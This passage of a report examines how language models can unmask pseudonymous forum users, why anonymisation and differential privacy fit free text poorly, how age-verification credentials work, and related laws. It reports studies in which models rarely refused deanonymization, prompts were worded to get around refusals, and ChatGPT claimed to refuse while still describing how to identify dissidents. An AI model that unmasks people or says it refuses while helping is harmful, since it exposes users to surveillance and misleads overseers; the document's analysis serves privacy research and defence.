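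Platforms could also shorten the history that strangers can see, for example by hiding a user's older posts from the profile page. The film test suggests that this would help, because accounts with less in common were much harder to link. The posts would remain in their original threads, though, and an attacker could still collect them with a search engine. To prevent that, the site would have to remove the username from old posts or take the posts down, which would deprive readers of years of useful answers. Lermen and colleagues argue that free text needs the same caution as other sensitive data, but note that it is also what makes online communities valuable.

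### Why the usual guarantees fit free text poorly

Organizations that publish tables of personal data can limit the risk with two well-known mathematical methods. Both depend on a structure that ordinary writing lacks.

Sweeney helped develop *k*-anonymity after her work on hospital data. It requires every combination of identifying fields in a table to belong to at least *k* people. A hospital that wants *k* = 5 can replace birth dates with decades and ZIP codes with regions until each combination covers at least five patients.

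Any sentence in a forum history could help identify its writer. Suppose a publisher reduces each history to independent yes-or-no traits, such as whether the person has a dog, and each trait applies to half of all users. Twenty traits give 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations, so in a dataset of 10,000 people, about 99% would have a unique combination. To average at least five people per combination, the publisher could keep no more than ten traits. Ten traits give about ten people per combination (10,000 / 2¹⁰), and an eleventh lowers the average to just below five. AutoProfiler, the profiling system described earlier, extracted an average of 86 attributes from each active Reddit user. Real traits are correlated, so the exact numbers would differ, but a publisher would still have to delete most of what people wrote.

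Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect what the publisher releases. A method *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

A small ε means the result would have been almost as likely without that person. This works well for counts. If 4,000 forum members mention diabetes, the forum can add random noise to the number before publishing it. With ε = 0.5, the standard method changes the count by two on average, which hardly matters for a count of 4,000 but hides whether any particular member is included.

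Differential privacy works badly for publishing a comment, because the comment consists entirely of one person's data. With ε = 1, any published version could be at most e (about 2.7) times as likely given the person's actual comment as given any other comment, so readers could learn very little about what the person wrote. Some methods replace each word at random with a similar one and guarantee privacy for each word separately. The combined guarantee weakens as the text gets longer. For 100 words at ε = 1 each, the total ε is 100 and the limit becomes e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, which rules out practically nothing.

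A publisher can instead train a model with differential privacy and release text that the model generates. This synthetic text can preserve broad patterns for research, but a forum can't replace its members' conversations with it. Xin and colleagues found that differential privacy somewhat reduced leakage from text but made the text much less useful.

### Attacking a dataset before releasing it

A publisher without a mathematical guarantee of privacy can test its data by running the attack on it before release. Li's agent cost less than fifty cents to run on each of Anthropic's interviews, so testing all 1,250 would have cost less than $625. Anthropic could then have removed or edited the transcripts that led to a name. It also knew who the participants were, so it could have checked whether those names were correct, which no outside researcher has been able to do.

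Such a test is better at finding problems than at ruling them out. Suppose 1% of the records in a set of 100,000 are identifiable, which would be 1,000 people. A publisher that tests a random sample of 300 records would still have a 5% chance of finding none of them (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testing every record avoids the sampling problem, but the result holds only for the model and sources the publisher used. A newer model may identify more people, as Fable 5.2 did after Opus 5.5, and nobody can recall a dataset once others have downloaded it.

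Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which the only generally effective protection for supposedly anonymous tables was not to release them. This is probably still the safest rule for text that people wrote in confidence. Instead of releasing the text, an organization can let approved researchers analyse it on the organization's computers and take away only the results.

### How often do models refuse?

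Desai and colleagues found that models rarely refuse to name an author. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, but each refused for fewer than 2% of the texts over a direct connection. Fable 5.2 gave no name for 6.9% of texts when answers such as "anonymous" are included. Most of those answers cited a lack of evidence. Only 50 of its 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person.

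In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments (26%), compared with 14 (1%) through the direct connection. The study does not establish why. The comparison shows that a company can make the same model refuse far more often without training a new one, though Fable 5.2 still answered for about three quarters of the comments in Claude Code. Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publication.

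Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, sent ChatGPT 110 requests for advice related to surveillance through its public website, without logging in. Half were in plain language and half used wording designed to get around refusals. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance in response to 73 of them (66.4%), including 33 of the 55 plain requests.

ChatGPT accepted 12 of 17 requests about targeting individuals (70.6%). This is not its acceptance rate for deanonymization alone, because the requests covered several subjects, including unmasking an anonymous account, profiling a person from their name and city, and predicting who would join a protest. The 17 requests also mixed plain and adversarial wording. With so few requests, one more refusal would have lowered the rate by about six points.

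Hussain did not design the collection to estimate how often ChatGPT complies in general, and developed the requests partly from ChatGPT's responses to early versions. The study also judged only the written advice, without testing whether following it would identify the right person. Its more useful finding is that ChatGPT can say it refuses and still help, so a company that checked only the opening sentence would wrongly count such a response as a success. In one case, ChatGPT declined to help identify or suppress political dissidents, then described how a surveillance system would identify them.

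### Why the requests look ordinary

Model companies have trouble recognizing deanonymization because it consists of everyday tasks. The attack by Lermen and colleagues summarizes posts, searches for similar profiles and ranks the candidates. A forum moderator might similarly ask for a summary of a member's posts, and a recruiter might ask which candidate best fits a job description. The attack is harmful only because of its purpose, which the user doesn't have to reveal. Researchers have already circumvented models' safeguards in this kind of work.

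Monitoring can also flag many innocent conversations, because most users are doing nothing wrong. Suppose that 100 of every ten million conversations are attempts to unmask someone, and that a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag 90 real attempts and about 10,000 innocent conversations. Blocking every flagged conversation would annoy more than 100 legitimate users for each attack stopped, and having staff read them all would intrude on those users' privacy.

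Mass profiling should be easier to spot than a single search, because an account that investigates thousands of strangers behaves unlike almost any other. Companies do catch some larger operations. Hussain cites a February 2025 report in which OpenAI said it had banned accounts it attributed to China. The users had worked on a tool for finding human rights demonstrations on social media and intended to pass the results to the Chinese authorities. Such reports don't show how many similar projects a company has missed.

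### Should an assistant ever help?

Of the volunteers who read their own dossiers, 42% thought assistants should usually refuse requests for a profile of a person, 14% thought they should usually help, and 44% chose neither.

Refusing these searches can also block people who use them to protect themselves. A tenant may want to check a landlord before paying a deposit, and a person with a pseudonymous account may want to know whether a stranger could trace it. A blanket refusal would stop people from testing their own exposure while attackers used other tools. But an assistant can't easily tell whether an account belongs to the person asking. Companies could ask users to prove they own it, for example by posting a code from it, though this would create a record linking the user to the pseudonym.

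Paleka and colleagues want companies to treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as a serious form of misuse and to measure models' ability to carry them out before release, as they do for cyberattacks. Companies could adapt the studies' tests by recruiting volunteers who can check the answers or by collecting unpublished texts from consenting authors. Repeating the same test on each new model would have revealed the jump in ability from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 before Fable 5.2's release.

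A company that found such a jump could add refusals and also remove usernames from forum posts before training on them, since models mostly name writers they know from training. No published experiment shows how much this would help, and removing usernames would not stop an agent that reads the same posts on the web. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't monitor how people use them or withdraw downloaded copies. Open-weight models were already among the most successful in Wen and Li's tests.

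## Can age be checked without creating a record that identifies the user?

Thieves can't steal a file linking usernames to legal names if no one creates it. More than twenty years ago, cryptographers worked out how a person can prove one fact from an official record, such as being over 18, without revealing the rest. The systems available in December 2026 offer only part of that protection, and the most reliable ones still require someone to check the user's identity once.

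### Who learns what

Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues explain in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) that the main methods of checking age differ in who does the check and when. In this table, the checker is whoever establishes the user's age.

| Method | What the site learns | What the checker learns | What they could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document upload | Whether the user is old enough, or the whole document if the site does the check itself | Name, birth date, often a picture of the face, and usually which site the user wants to enter | All of this |
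| Facial age estimation | Whether the user looks old enough | A picture of the face, unless the software runs on the user's device | The picture |
| Bank or phone company | Whether the user is old enough, sometimes also a name or birth date | Which site its customer is visiting, and when | A log of visits under the customer's name |
| Signal from the device or app store | An age or age range, which the site has to take on trust | The user's age, which can stay on the device | The age setting |
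| Digital credential with single-use tokens | Whether the user is old enough, and a serial number | The user's identity, and which serial numbers they received | Serial numbers that link the site's records to the checker's |
| Digital credential with zero-knowledge proofs | Whether the user is old enough | The user's identity, but not where they use the credential | Nothing in the proof that links the two sets of records |

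With an upload or a bank check, users prove their age just before they enter a site, so the checker usually learns which site they are visiting. A bank could discover, for example, that a customer gambles. Lueks and colleagues consider this leak very hard or impossible to remove, and recommend against such checks in most cases.

An age signal from the device creates little new data, because the phone already stores much about its owner. But the site can't verify the signal, and the method gives Apple and Google more power. Lueks and colleagues still prefer device signals and parental controls. They argue that young people can get around every method, so it makes sense to choose one that does little harm to users' privacy.

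Some facial age estimation systems run entirely on the user's phone. Others send the picture to a company that promises to delete it. *Part D* of Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial summarizes the policies of ten providers. Most commit to deleting pictures or never storing them, but two describe retention as configurable, so whether they keep pictures may depend on the client.

### How accurate is facial age estimation?

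The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age estimation software on millions of official photographs. Estimates are often several years off, so a service for adults typically passes only people who look at least 25 and sends everyone else to another check.

In the August 2025 update of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), the share of 17-year-olds who would wrongly pass at that mark ranged from 1.9% to 52% across 33 algorithms. Even the two best algorithms needed a pass mark of 26 to keep the share down to 1%. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gives 1.7% as the lowest false positive rate at a pass mark of 25 in May 2026, but does not specify which ages this covers.

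The high pass mark mostly affects young adults. The algorithm that passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds passed only 3% of 18-year-olds and 10% of 20-year-olds. About 97% of 18-year-olds would need a second check, compared with 14% of adults aged 18 to 71 if every age is equally common. The second check often requires an identity document, so facial estimation spares most older adults, but hardly any 18-year-olds, from showing one. The documents in the Discord breach came from users who had disputed the result of an age check.

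Error rates also vary between groups. One of the two best algorithms passed 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, 0.3% of boys born there and none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. The photographs were taken in immigration offices, under better conditions than most selfies. The same algorithm's error rate for girls aged 14 to 17 rose from 1.2% to 3.9% with webcam pictures from border crossings.

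Lower age limits cause similar problems. In the Australian trial, 63% of 12-year-olds passed a check for users aged 13 and over, while 24% of 13-year-olds failed it. A check for users aged 16 and over wrongly rejected 8.5% of 16-year-olds. Many people that young have no identity document to show instead.

### How a digital credential works

A digital credential separates the identity check from the visit to the site. Suppose Anna Berg, the invented forum user from the earlier example, wants to prove that she is over 18:

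1. Anna proves her identity once to an issuer, such as a government office or her bank. The issuer gives her phone a statement containing her name, her birth date and "over 18: yes". It adds a digital signature, a number that only the issuer can produce but anyone can check, and ties the statement to a secret key on her phone.
2. A wallet app stores the signed statement on the phone.
3. A site asks whether she is over 18 and sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
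4. Anna approves the request. Her phone uses the statement, the secret key and the random number to compute a proof.
5. The site checks the proof with the issuer's public key and lets her in. It only needs to record "over 18".

The aim is a double-blind check, in which the issuer doesn't learn which site Anna visits and the site doesn't learn who she is.

**Selective disclosure** means the phone reveals only the field the site needs. In one method, the issuer computes a code from each field and some random digits, then signs the list of codes instead of the fields. The phone reveals "over 18: yes" with its random digits. The site recomputes the code and checks that it is on the signed list, but it can't work out Anna's name or birth date from the other codes.

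*An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) explains that the international standard for mobile driving licences includes a series of "age over X" answers, which let holders prove they are over a certain age without giving a birth date. The standard also has an online mode, in which the site gets the answer directly from the authority that issued the licence, so that authority can learn where people use their licences.

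### How a repeated number identifies the user

An age check that hides the user's name and birth date can still link her accounts if her phone sends the same signature every time. Suppose Anna posts as "greylag" on a debt forum and as "tideline" on an illness site. Both sites check her age with the same credential, and its signature begins with 7F3A. One site stores "greylag, 7F3A" and the other "tideline, 7F3A". Anyone with both files can link her accounts by matching the signatures, however carefully she kept the subjects of her posts separate. If the issuer's file contains "Anna Berg, 7F3A", a second match reveals her name.

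The credential has recreated the dangerous record in three pieces, although neither site ever received her name.

With **single-use tokens**, the issuer gives Anna's phone a batch of vouchers that all mean "over 18" but have different serial numbers, and the phone uses each only once. The debt forum might store 7F3A and the illness site B210, so the two sites can't link her accounts by comparing these numbers. But the issuer may have recorded that both vouchers went to Anna. If the issuer shares its records with either site, or a thief steals both the issuer's and a site's records, the site or thief can link her name to her account there. Lueks and colleagues therefore consider such tokens less private than full anonymous credentials.

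A **blind signature** hides the serial number from the issuer too. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) describes it as a way to separate the issue of a single-use credential from its later use. In one common version, the phone disguises the serial number *m* with a random number *r*. The issuer has a public exponent *e* and a secret exponent *d*, chosen so that they cancel out, and all calculations keep only the remainder after division by a large public number. The phone sends *m* × *r*ᵉ, and the issuer signs it:

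(*m* × *r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ × *r*

The phone divides by *r* and gets *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on a serial number the issuer has never seen. The issuer uses this key only for adults, so the signature means "over 18". Even if the issuer and the site share all their records, they can't match the serial number to Anna.

**Zero-knowledge proofs** let a user reuse one credential many times. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A simple version with small numbers shows how this is possible.

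Suppose Anna wants to prove that she knows a secret exponent, 7. Everyone knows that 2 raised to that exponent leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. She picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16. The site replies with a random challenge, 3. Anna computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, divides by 11 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, and sends the remainder, 3. The site checks that 2³ and 16 × 13³ leave the same remainder when divided by 23, which is 8 in both cases.

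This is convincing because Anna sent the 16 before she saw the challenge, and someone without the secret could have prepared for only one of the possible challenges. It doesn't reveal the 7, because someone who knew the challenge beforehand could produce an identical-looking exchange without knowing it, by choosing the final answer first and working backwards to a suitable opening number. In practice, the numbers are so large that nobody can find the secret by trying every possibility.

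An anonymous credential applies the same idea to a longer statement. The phone proves that it has an approved issuer's signature on a credential containing "over 18: yes", without sending the signature. It uses new random numbers for each proof, so two proofs share no identifying number. Even if a site shares its records with the issuer, the proof doesn't help them identify the user, because the issuer has never seen it.

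### Other ways to link two visits

*An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020) points out that anonymous credentials protect people only if the connection is anonymous too. Otherwise, a phone can still reveal who its owner is, even if the proof it sends does not. If Anna visits both sites from the same home internet address, the sites can link her visits by comparing addresses instead of signatures.

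Letting issuers cancel lost or stolen credentials can create another number that sites see repeatedly. An issuer may publish a list showing which credentials are still valid. If every site Anna visits has to check position 48,213 on list 12, that position identifies her as reliably as a serial number. *ShadowPath* (2026) proposes that the wallet look up the entry itself and prove that the credential is valid without revealing its position.

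The issuer's identity can also narrow the search, because a site normally has to know whose signature it is checking. A Latvian issuer, for example, might reduce the candidate pool from about 450 million people in the EU to fewer than two million. That is nearly eight bits of information about a user who may never have mentioned a country.

### What people could use in December 2026

The European Commission presented its age verification app, a template that countries can adapt, in April 2026. TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity* explains that the phone scans an identity document and stores the data locally. To enter a restricted site, the user scans a QR code with the app, which confirms only that they meet the age requirement. TechRadar reports that the design uses zero-knowledge proofs, but how much a national version hides about the user will depend on how the country builds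 it.

Researchers found flaws in the EU's age verification app within hours. According to heise's *EU age verification app*, the security expert Paul Moore showed that the app protected its PIN poorly and that someone could switch off its fingerprint or face check. A second researcher, Baptiste Robert, confirmed the findings. Later that month, the European Commission (2026) urged countries to introduce age verification quickly and to have independent experts check the security of their apps. It also plans to publish a list of approved providers.

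The Commission has improved the app's security since April, but in July Moore bypassed it in two new ways. He built a browser extension that imitated the app without checking a document. A second extension forwarded a site's QR code to another phone, which returned a genuine proof of age. These bypasses would let children into restricted sites, but they don't expose the data of people who use the app properly. The weak PIN protection threatened privacy more directly because it concerned data stored on the phone.

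The EU's digital identity wallets will hold documents such as identity cards and driving licences. *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) reports that the Commission wants the wallets to become the long-term basis for age checks. EU law requires wallets to make unlinkability possible when a service doesn't need to identify the user. But digital rights groups warned in Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) that the safeguards weren't ready and that wallets could make Europeans easier to track.

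EU member states were supposed to offer digital identity wallets by December 24, 2026. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that 24 of the 27 would miss the deadline. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported that by December 2, a Latvian official was predicting that practically no country would meet it. The Commission was still working on the certification requirements. Some countries have started anyway. Liang's *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (2026) reports that Romania has launched ROWallet.

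*Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023) reports that older anonymous credentials were hard to tie to ordinary phones and hard for issuers to cancel at scale, problems that held the technology back for years. Google's Longfellow software creates zero-knowledge proofs from the signatures that many digital documents already use. Frigo, Geoghegan and Shelat explain in *Longfellow Zero Knowledge Credentials* that issuers therefore don't need to replace those documents.

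Google published the code in July 2025 (Stapelberg, 2025, *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*). Germany's Sparkasse savings banks, which have more than 50 million customers, had just agreed to offer age checks through a wallet (Stapelberg, 2025, *We are announcing Sparkasse as our first national credential partner*). In September 2026 Google gave Longfellow to a foundation under Linux Foundation Europe. Shelat (2026) says in *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation* that the move will make Longfellow independent of any one company.

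The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the code in August 2025 and found 13 issues, two of them severe (*Google Longfellow*, 2025). One severe flaw made it possible to bypass the check on a credential's contents, which could let someone prove a false age. A less serious flaw could reveal hidden values through the time a calculation took. Mistakes in the program can therefore compromise privacy even if the mathematics is sound. In March 2026, Lueks and colleagues described Google's approach as very complex and not yet verified by the wider cryptography community.

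### What a credential cannot prevent

Most credentials still begin with an identity check. The issuer may already have the information, as a bank does, but a new verification company would have to collect documents or pictures of faces, which thieves could steal even if no site received them.

Some people can't get a credential. Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 11% of American adults have no driver's licence or similar photo ID. Others have no suitable phone, or are visiting from a country whose documents the system doesn't accept. Sites can offer these people another method, but it may be less private. For example, a foreign visitor might have to upload a passport where a German citizen could use an anonymous credential.

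People can also lend credentials. An adult can prove their age on a child's phone, or let a child use an account that has already passed the check. Moore's second extension shows that one phone can automatically supply proofs of age for users elsewhere. This is hard to detect because the proofs are unlinkable, so a site's operator can't tell whether a thousand proofs came from a thousand adults or from one.

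Issuers can partly deter people from sharing credentials by limiting the number of tokens each person receives, or by using schemes that identify holders who use a credential more often than allowed. *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* concludes that some linkability seems inevitable if the aim is to deter sharing. Designers therefore have to choose between stricter enforcement and stronger privacy.

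Moore expects governments to respond to failures by demanding proof of identity. In TechRadar's *The EU’s age verification app has a privacy problem*, the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel also raises objections that are "much more fundamental than a bug in an app". The Commission told TechRadar that it also relies on parents, and that the app is meant to keep children from seeing inappropriate content by accident. An imperfect check could achieve that more modest goal. The bypasses also do not show that governments will abandon anonymous proofs. *The EU's Age Verification Fix May Create More Problems Than it Solves* (Soares, 2026) reports a different criticism from researchers and civil society groups, that the policy may address the wrong problem.

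Even an anonymous age check can encourage sites to track people. If a site has no accounts, it has to repeat the check on every visit or find a way to recognize returning users. Lueks and colleagues warn that this gives sites a reason to require accounts, and people who used to browse without one would then leave a history under a lasting name.

Credentials also cannot hide what someone writes after the check. If Anna's debt forum used zero-knowledge proofs, a thief would find only a list of usernames marked "over 18", which would not help identify her. But her posts would still reveal her job, her hobby and her sister's city. The attacks by Lermen and colleagues used no verification records, so they would work just as well if every user had proved their age anonymously.

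### Proving that a user is human

The same tools can prove that an account belongs to a person and not a bot. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler and colleagues propose a credential that would do this without revealing who the person is. An issuer would give each person at most one, and neither the issuer nor the sites could trace its use, even if they shared their records.

To limit the number of accounts a person can open, a site has to recognize a credential it has seen before. The phone can make this possible by computing a number from a secret and the site's name. Anna's phone would always produce the same number for the debt forum but an unrelated one for the illness site. The forum could then refuse her a second account, but the two sites couldn't link greylag to tideline by comparing the numbers.

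Enrolment for a personhood credential is harder than for an age check. An issuer can give an adult two age credentials and both will be true, but a person with two personhood credentials could pose as two people. The issuer therefore has to keep track of whom it has already served, perhaps through identity documents or biometric data. A personhood credential also doesn't show who wrote a post, because its holder can lend it to someone else or publish text from a language model.

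A number that stays the same within a site also reduces privacy. Someone who abandons an account to escape a stalker may want to return to the same forum under a new name. If the forum stores the number beside both usernames, anyone who steals those records can link the two accounts.

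## Does this strengthen the privacy case against mandatory verification?

Most of the age-check laws in force in December 2026 require services to establish users' ages but not their identities. However, services often check ages using identity documents, which leaves records of the kind that thieves have stolen. Whether language models strengthen the privacy case against these laws depends on which methods the laws allow and how easily an attacker could identify a user without such records.

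### What the laws require

In Britain, the Online Safety Act has required services that publish pornography to use "highly effective" age checks since January 2025. Since July 2025, social media services have had the same duty if they allow pornography or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) explains that the regulator accepts several methods, but not a user's own statement of their age.

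The Act sets no minimum age for social media, but the government plans to add one. *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media* (Smalley, 2026) reports that regulations published on December 8 would bar under-16s from the largest platforms starting May 26, 2027, if Parliament approves them. These platforms include Reddit and Discord, where most people use pseudonyms.

According to *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), Ofcom considers four methods reliable for checking whether someone is at least 16: matching a photo ID to a live picture, consulting bank records, using a digital ID service, and estimating age from a face with a second check as backup. Stanciuc writes that all four require some form of photo ID, though face estimates presumably require it only when someone's age is in doubt.

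Since December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that teenagers most often encountered photo-based checks or were simply asked their age.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to protect minors but does not require them to collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor. Lueks and colleagues conclude that EU law recommends age checks for risky services but does not outright require them. Member states can go further, and Germany requires sites with hardcore pornography to use approved systems that identify each user once and authenticate them on every visit. Another German law requires digital services to allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where feasible. Lueks and colleagues warn that age checks may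 conflict with this law if they force people to open accounts.

None of these laws goes as far as South Korea's former real-name rule, which made large sites store the identity of everyone who posted.

*Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (Liu and Scheffler, 2026) counted 25 US states that had age-check laws for online pornography in January 2026. Sixteen of these laws list a traditional identity document as an acceptable method, usually alongside others. Eighteen forbid companies to keep personal information after the check, and another five forbid them to keep it at any time. However, the industry analyst Craig Keefner told Krebs that such laws do little to stop companies from keeping scans. Both accounts may be right, because a ban on storage achieves little if nobody inspects the companies' servers.

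The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). The justices mainly disagreed about how strictly to examine it. Under strict scrutiny, the toughest test for laws that restrict speech, Texas would have had to show that no less restrictive law would work. The majority used intermediate scrutiny, under which a law may burden adults' speech if it serves an important interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. According to SCOTUSblog, the majority described proving one's age as a "modest burden". Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the Court should have applied strict scrutiny because the law impedes adults' access to constitutionally protected speech based on its content.

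The ruling does not settle whether states may require age checks for social media. AEI's *Understanding Why the Supreme Court’s Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) points out that the Texas law covers only sites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. EFF, a digital rights group that opposed the law, also reads the ruling as limited to certain sexual material.

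Courts have nevertheless let several states enforce broader laws. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025) reports that the justices let Mississippi enforce its social media law while the case continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the law was probably unconstitutional. Mullin's *Two States Can Now Restrict Social Media Access* (2026) reports that in October 2026, appeals courts issued opinions allowing Florida and Georgia to enforce theirs.

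New York and California restrict features instead of whole platforms. California's laws take effect on January 1, 2027 (Alajaji, 2026, *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*), and New York's rules follow on January 25. New Yorkers who skip the age check can still use a platform, but they see only posts from accounts they have chosen, in a fixed order, and get no notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. (anoni.net community, 2026, *Age assurance rules and data handling for social media platforms*).

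A platform in New York that accepts government ID must normally offer another method too. According to the article's Chinese edition, companies must delete or de-identify the data they used for a check as soon as they finish. But they must keep a record of the check's date, method and result attached to the account for five years.

### Do the checks protect children?

Supporters want to keep children away from pornography and from features they consider harmful. DCMS, the British department responsible for the under-16 ban, says in its *Fact sheet* (2026) that nine in ten parents backed a ban in a national consultation. New York's attorney general links recommended feeds and late-night notifications to depression, anxiety and lost sleep among children. Alabama's pornography law, as Liu and Scheffler quote it, aims "to prevent pornography exposure and addiction to minors".

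The British checks seem to stop some children from reaching pornography. Ofcom monitored the online activity of children aged 8 to 14 and found that 8% visited pornography services. Half of these children reached only sites with age checks, and 87% of the visits lasted under 30 seconds. Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026) presents this as evidence of deterrence, but notes that some children may have been moving quickly between sites to find one without a check. Such sites are easy to find, making up a third of the first-page results in Ofcom's tests of Google and more than half on Bing.

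A virtual private network (VPN) can make a British user appear to be in a country without age checks. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult sites this way and found only one that seemed to block VPNs. Ofcom estimates that daily VPN users in Britain rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million after the checks began, but it does not know how many of the new users are children. In a survey, 5% of children said they had used a VPN to reach content or features meant for older people, and others may have done so without admitting it.

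Australia's ban had changed less when researchers first measured it. The country's online safety regulator found that the share of children with accounts fell from 52% to 42%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026), but more than eight in ten were still using social media three months into the ban. The regulator blames weak checks by the platforms (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study*, 2026). A separate study of 408 adolescents found that more than 85% of under-16s were still using the restricted platforms, some through fake accounts or the accounts of friends and relatives. The government defended the ban by comparing it to minimum drinking ages (iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*), presumably because those laws can be useful even though many teenagers break them.

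When checks fail, regulators have a reason to demand stronger ones, which tend to need more data. Some platforms prefer age inference, which estimates a user's age from their activity and requires no document. Griffiths (2026), writing to the British government on Ofcom's behalf, said the evidence did not yet show that age inference could support an under-16 ban effectively while preserving privacy. Ofcom has since told platforms that their current inference methods will not be good enough, which pushes them towards the four methods on its October list.

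### The objections that came before language models

Campaigners had three main objections to mandatory verification long before anyone tested language models on pseudonymous accounts. Thieves may steal the data it collects, companies and governments may use that data to watch people, and adults may give up lawful speech to avoid the check. EFF's *Age Verification and Age Gating* raises all three and argues that every method requires users to provide information that "links their offline identity to their online activity". Buckley (2026), in *Act Now to Stop California’s Paternalistic and Privacy-Destroying Social Media Ban*, wrote that one of the Californian bills "would destroy online anonymity".

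Past breaches support the first objection. The evidence for deterrence is newer and comes mostly from Britain, where estimated daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after checks began. Some of the missing visitors were children, whom the law was meant to keep out, and others may have been using a VPN that the traffic data did not capture. In a survey by a child protection charity, however, 47% of adults said they had watched less pornography since the checks began.

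Worries about data explain part of this. Ofcom surveyed former visitors who did not plan to return because of concerns about proving their age, and found that 76% did not want to share personal information and 71% did not trust the companies that run the checks. Because Ofcom selected this group for its concerns, the percentages do not show how many adults the checks put off. They also do not show how many people would stop posting about debt or illness if a forum asked for their age. A small support forum may be harder to replace than a pornography site, because there may be no similar forum to join.

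### Does a leaked record now expose more?

A language model can link an account exposed in a leak to its owner's accounts on other sites, as in the example of Anna Berg. One could therefore argue that models strengthen the case against verification, because each theft now exposes more writing and nobody can take back the stolen file.

No campaign group seems to have made this argument in full. EFF comes closest, since it fears that de-identified data from New York's checks could leak and that someone could then identify the people in it. The rest of the argument follows from combining the known breaches with the tests by Lermen and colleagues.

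Suppose a leak reveals who owns one account, and that person has three others. If a model finds each of them 8.5% of the time, as in the film test at 90% precision, the chance of finding at least one is about 23% (1 − 0.915³). At the 67.3% rate from the split Reddit histories, it is about 97%. Both figures assume that the three attempts are independent. The added harm therefore depends on how well models link accounts that discuss different subjects. The film test is the better guide for people who keep their subjects apart, but it may still overstate the attacker's success because it left out accounts with no film in common.

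A defender of these laws could reply that the model causes the extra harm, and that it could link the four accounts without the stolen file. This is true, but without the file the attacker might never learn the owner's name.

A better reply is that many stolen records, like the licences from IDScan.net, contain no usernames and so give a model much less to start from. The case against verification grows stronger mainly where someone stores account names together with identities.

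### Do pseudonyms fail anyway?

The same tests can suggest the opposite conclusion. If models can already name the people behind most pseudonyms, an identity record reduces their privacy only a little further. Few people defend this view openly, though Luc Rocher worried that readers of the research would conclude that privacy is dead. The *Paxton* majority also considered the burden on adults small, but its reason was that pornography sites and other industries already used the same methods.

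A simple calculation shows where the argument fails. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker can name a user from posts alone, and *L* the chance that the attacker can get a leaked record with the user's name and username. If the two are independent, the total risk is

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *L*

The table uses an invented *L* of 5%, because nobody knows how often verification providers lose data. The first two values of *p* come from the agent tests by Lermen and colleagues, and the third is an assumption.

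| User | Risk from posts alone | Risk with a stored record | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News user in the test | 67% | 68.7% | 1.02 times |
| Reddit user who asked for career advice | 25% | 28.8% | 1.15 times |
| Someone who hides carefully | 2% | 6.9% | 3.4 times |

An identity record hardly changes the risk for people whose posts already identify them, but it more than triples the risk for the careful user, whose pseudonym still protects them. To show that the added risk is small for nearly everyone, supporters of verification would need evidence that models can also identify people who try to hide, and no test has measured this.

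Automated accounts are a separate reason to favour verification. If one operator can use language models to run thousands of convincing accounts, a site has more need to know which accounts belong to people. Adler and colleagues make this case for personhood credentials, but their design keeps names separate from accounts. Proof of personhood may well become more valuable, but this does not justify storing names. An ordinary age check is a poor substitute for proof of personhood, since one adult can pass it for many accounts.

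### Why a guess is not the same as a record

The argument that pseudonyms fail anyway treats being guessed and being on file as the same loss. But a guess can be wrong. Even at 90% precision, one in ten of the names an attack gives belongs to somebody else, so the person accused can plausibly deny owning the account. That is much harder when a company holds a copy of their passport beside the username. (A record can also be wrong, as when a teenager uses a parent's licence.)

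A court can order a company to hand over its records. Platforms already store email and IP addresses, but a careful user can give an email address that reveals nothing and connect through a VPN. A document check removes that protection if the company keeps the user's name with the result, but a court cannot obtain a record that does not exist.

Inference is dangerous in a different way because it needs nobody's cooperation. A police force or an employer can run a model on public posts without a court order, and the platform has no chance to object or warn the user. A legal demand at least goes to a company that can refuse it or challenge it in court.

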